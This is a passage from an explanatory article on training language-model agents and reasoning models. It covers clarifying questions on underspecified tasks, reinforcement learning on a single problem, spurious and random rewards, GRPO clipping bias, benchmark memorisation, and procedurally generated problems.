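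These audits examined test sets, but training tasks built from repositories in the same way would probably have similar flaws unless someone screened them.

### Agents that can ask

If a missing detail isn't in the code, the user may still know it. Asking the user is then a way to gather information, like visiting the priest in the Heaven/Hell maze.

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested language-model agents on underspecified versions of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agents had trouble telling incomplete instructions from complete ones. When they asked the user about an incomplete task, they obtained important information and their performance improved by up to 74% over working without asking. These results suggest that the agents could use answers well but often failed to recognise when they needed them.

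Agents may find it harder to notice that an instruction is vague than that it is incomplete. In *LHAW* (2026), agents could question a simulated user who would discuss only the information the researchers had removed. The agents often made confident but wrong assumptions about vague phrases like "the file". Deleting the detail altogether could make the gap obvious enough to prompt a question.

An agent trained only on complete instructions has little reason to learn to ask clarifying questions, because they take time and never raise its reward. Designers therefore need to include some incomplete instructions in training, but keep some complete ones so that the agent doesn't learn to ask every time. They also need to know which questions are worth asking. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied 700 underspecified programming tasks to find which kinds of missing information were most closely linked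 to success, and what makes a question answerable.

A low score after a conversation can mean that the agent asked poor questions or that it wrote poor code. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark of 100 tasks in which agents build new software for a simulated client, scores the questions and the code separately.

### Training on a single problem

The experiments on grids, robots and drones mostly found that narrow training produces policies that generalise poorly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a counterexample when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small language model specialised in mathematics, on one problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that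 one, gave almost identical scores of 73.6% and 35.9%.

Training on another single problem worked nearly as well, with scores of 72.8% and 35.0%. In this problem, the pressure P of wind with speed V on a sail of area A is P = kAV³. The pressure is 4 when the area is 2 and the speed is 8, and the model has to find the speed when the area is 4 and the pressure is 32. The first set of values gives k = 4/(2 × 8³) = 1/256, so V³ = 2,048 and V is about 12.7. The untrained model could usually do everything except the final cube root, and it gave 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts. The answer used in training, 12.8, was slightly wrong.

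The model made 1,024 attempts at the sail problem, its only training example, in every training step. It got nearly all of them right within 100 steps, but its scores on other problems kept improving long after that. By step 1,860, it had overfitted to the sail problem, and its answers to it mixed the correct calculation with gibberish in several languages. Its answers to test problems were still readable, and it scored 74% on MATH500.

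The drone and grid policies started with random weights, so everything they knew came from training. A pretrained model already has some ability to solve problems that it never sees during reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning ability was already in the base model, since training on one example adds almost no knowledge.

Their control experiments support this, but also suggest much of the improvement came from better answer formatting. Before training, the model put its final answer in the required box in only 60% of its MATH500 responses. Rewarding it for any boxed answer to the sail problem, right or wrong, raised its score to 65.4%. This gain was about four fifths of the gain when the reward depended on the answer.

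The larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 51.0% to 75.4% when the researchers included the sail problem and a solution in its prompt. Reinforcement learning on the same problem raised its score to 79.2%, less than four points above the score with prompting. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that anyone who claims reinforcement learning has improved a model's reasoning should at least show that it beats prompting with examples.

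The results also depend on the model. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the sail problem raised its MATH500 score only from 40.8% to 45.8%, although training on all 1,209 problems did no better. A follow-up, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), found that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem could also improve performance in physics, chemistry and biology.

### Rewards unrelated to the right answer

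If training mostly brings out abilities the model already has, an inaccurate reward might work too. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and measuring the improvement on the MATH-500 benchmark.

| What earned the reward | Improvement in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
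| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of coin-toss rewards, which contain no information about mathematics, to a bias in GRPO that strengthens habits from pretraining. One such habit was working through problems in Python code without running it. Before training, the model's answers were right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with the inaccurate rewards increased the share of answers containing code from 65% to about 90% or more.

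The bias comes from a rule that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example with a limit of 20% in either direction. If a token has a probability of 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. Below 0.68, GRPO blocks rewards from lowering the probability further but still allows them to raise it. It would do the opposite above 1.02, but no probability can exceed 1. Random rewards therefore tend to make an already likely token more likely. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. Small random changes mostly stay within these limits, where the upward and downward pushes cancel out.

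Inaccurate rewards seldom helped models from the Llama and OLMo families, and some of those models got worse. Shao and colleagues also found that training on one example often failed to improve models outside the Qwen family.

Wu and colleagues instead argue that Qwen improved because it had memorised much of the benchmark. When they showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none of the problems exactly.

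This weakens the one-example result, because its largest improvement was on MATH500. The 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, is a better test because its questions are newer than the model's training data. Training on the sail problem raised the small Qwen model's score there from 4.6% to 7.1%, which is less than one extra question out of 30. Training on all 1,209 problems raised it only to 8.3%. The experiment is good evidence that narrow training can make a pretrained model's broad abilities easier to use, but much weaker evidence that it creates new ones.

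Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the individual token choices that account for the improvement from reinforcement learning. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on a large set of mathematics problems raised its score on 120 AIME questions from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's first choice of token wherever it differed from the original model's. This changed about 4% of the tokens and raised the score to 18.4%, nine tenths of the full improvement.

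Making the untrained model begin with "Alright", as the trained one did, raised its score to 13.2%. When the researchers kept that opening but used the untrained model's first choice wherever the two disagreed, the score was only 14.7%. The untrained model could evidently make most of the necessary decisions, but reinforcement learning had taught it to make some that it didn't previously favour. Researchers still disagree about whether such training adds abilities or mainly brings out existing ones.

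### Generated problems

A designer can generate new problems procedurally so that a model cannot recall published answers. This also provides as many training instances as the designer wants. Collections such as Reasoning Gym (2025) offer procedurally generated reasoning tasks with automatic checks.

Wu and colleagues wrote a generator that produces random arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 20 steps. The answers often have many decimal places, so a reward for exact matches would almost always be zero. They gave partial credit instead. For a model's answer a and a correct answer b, the reward is

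r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 8,586, an answer that is off by 0.5 earns about 0.75, and one that is off by 100 earns about 0.49.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, keeping 300 of each for validation. With accurate rewards, its performance improved steadily until it exceeded the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. The large improvement from random rewards on MATH-500 therefore doesn't extend to problems the model can't have memorised.

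Beating the best of 16 attempts doesn't prove that the model gained a new ability, since the untrained model might have done as well with more attempts. The validation problems came from the same generator and had the same number of steps as the training problems, so they test interpolation. Wu and colleagues believe the model learned to apply its skill at single-step arithmetic to longer calculations. A designer could find out how far that skill transfers by taking the model trained on five-step problems and testing it on ten-step ones, then on problems that require more than arithmetic.
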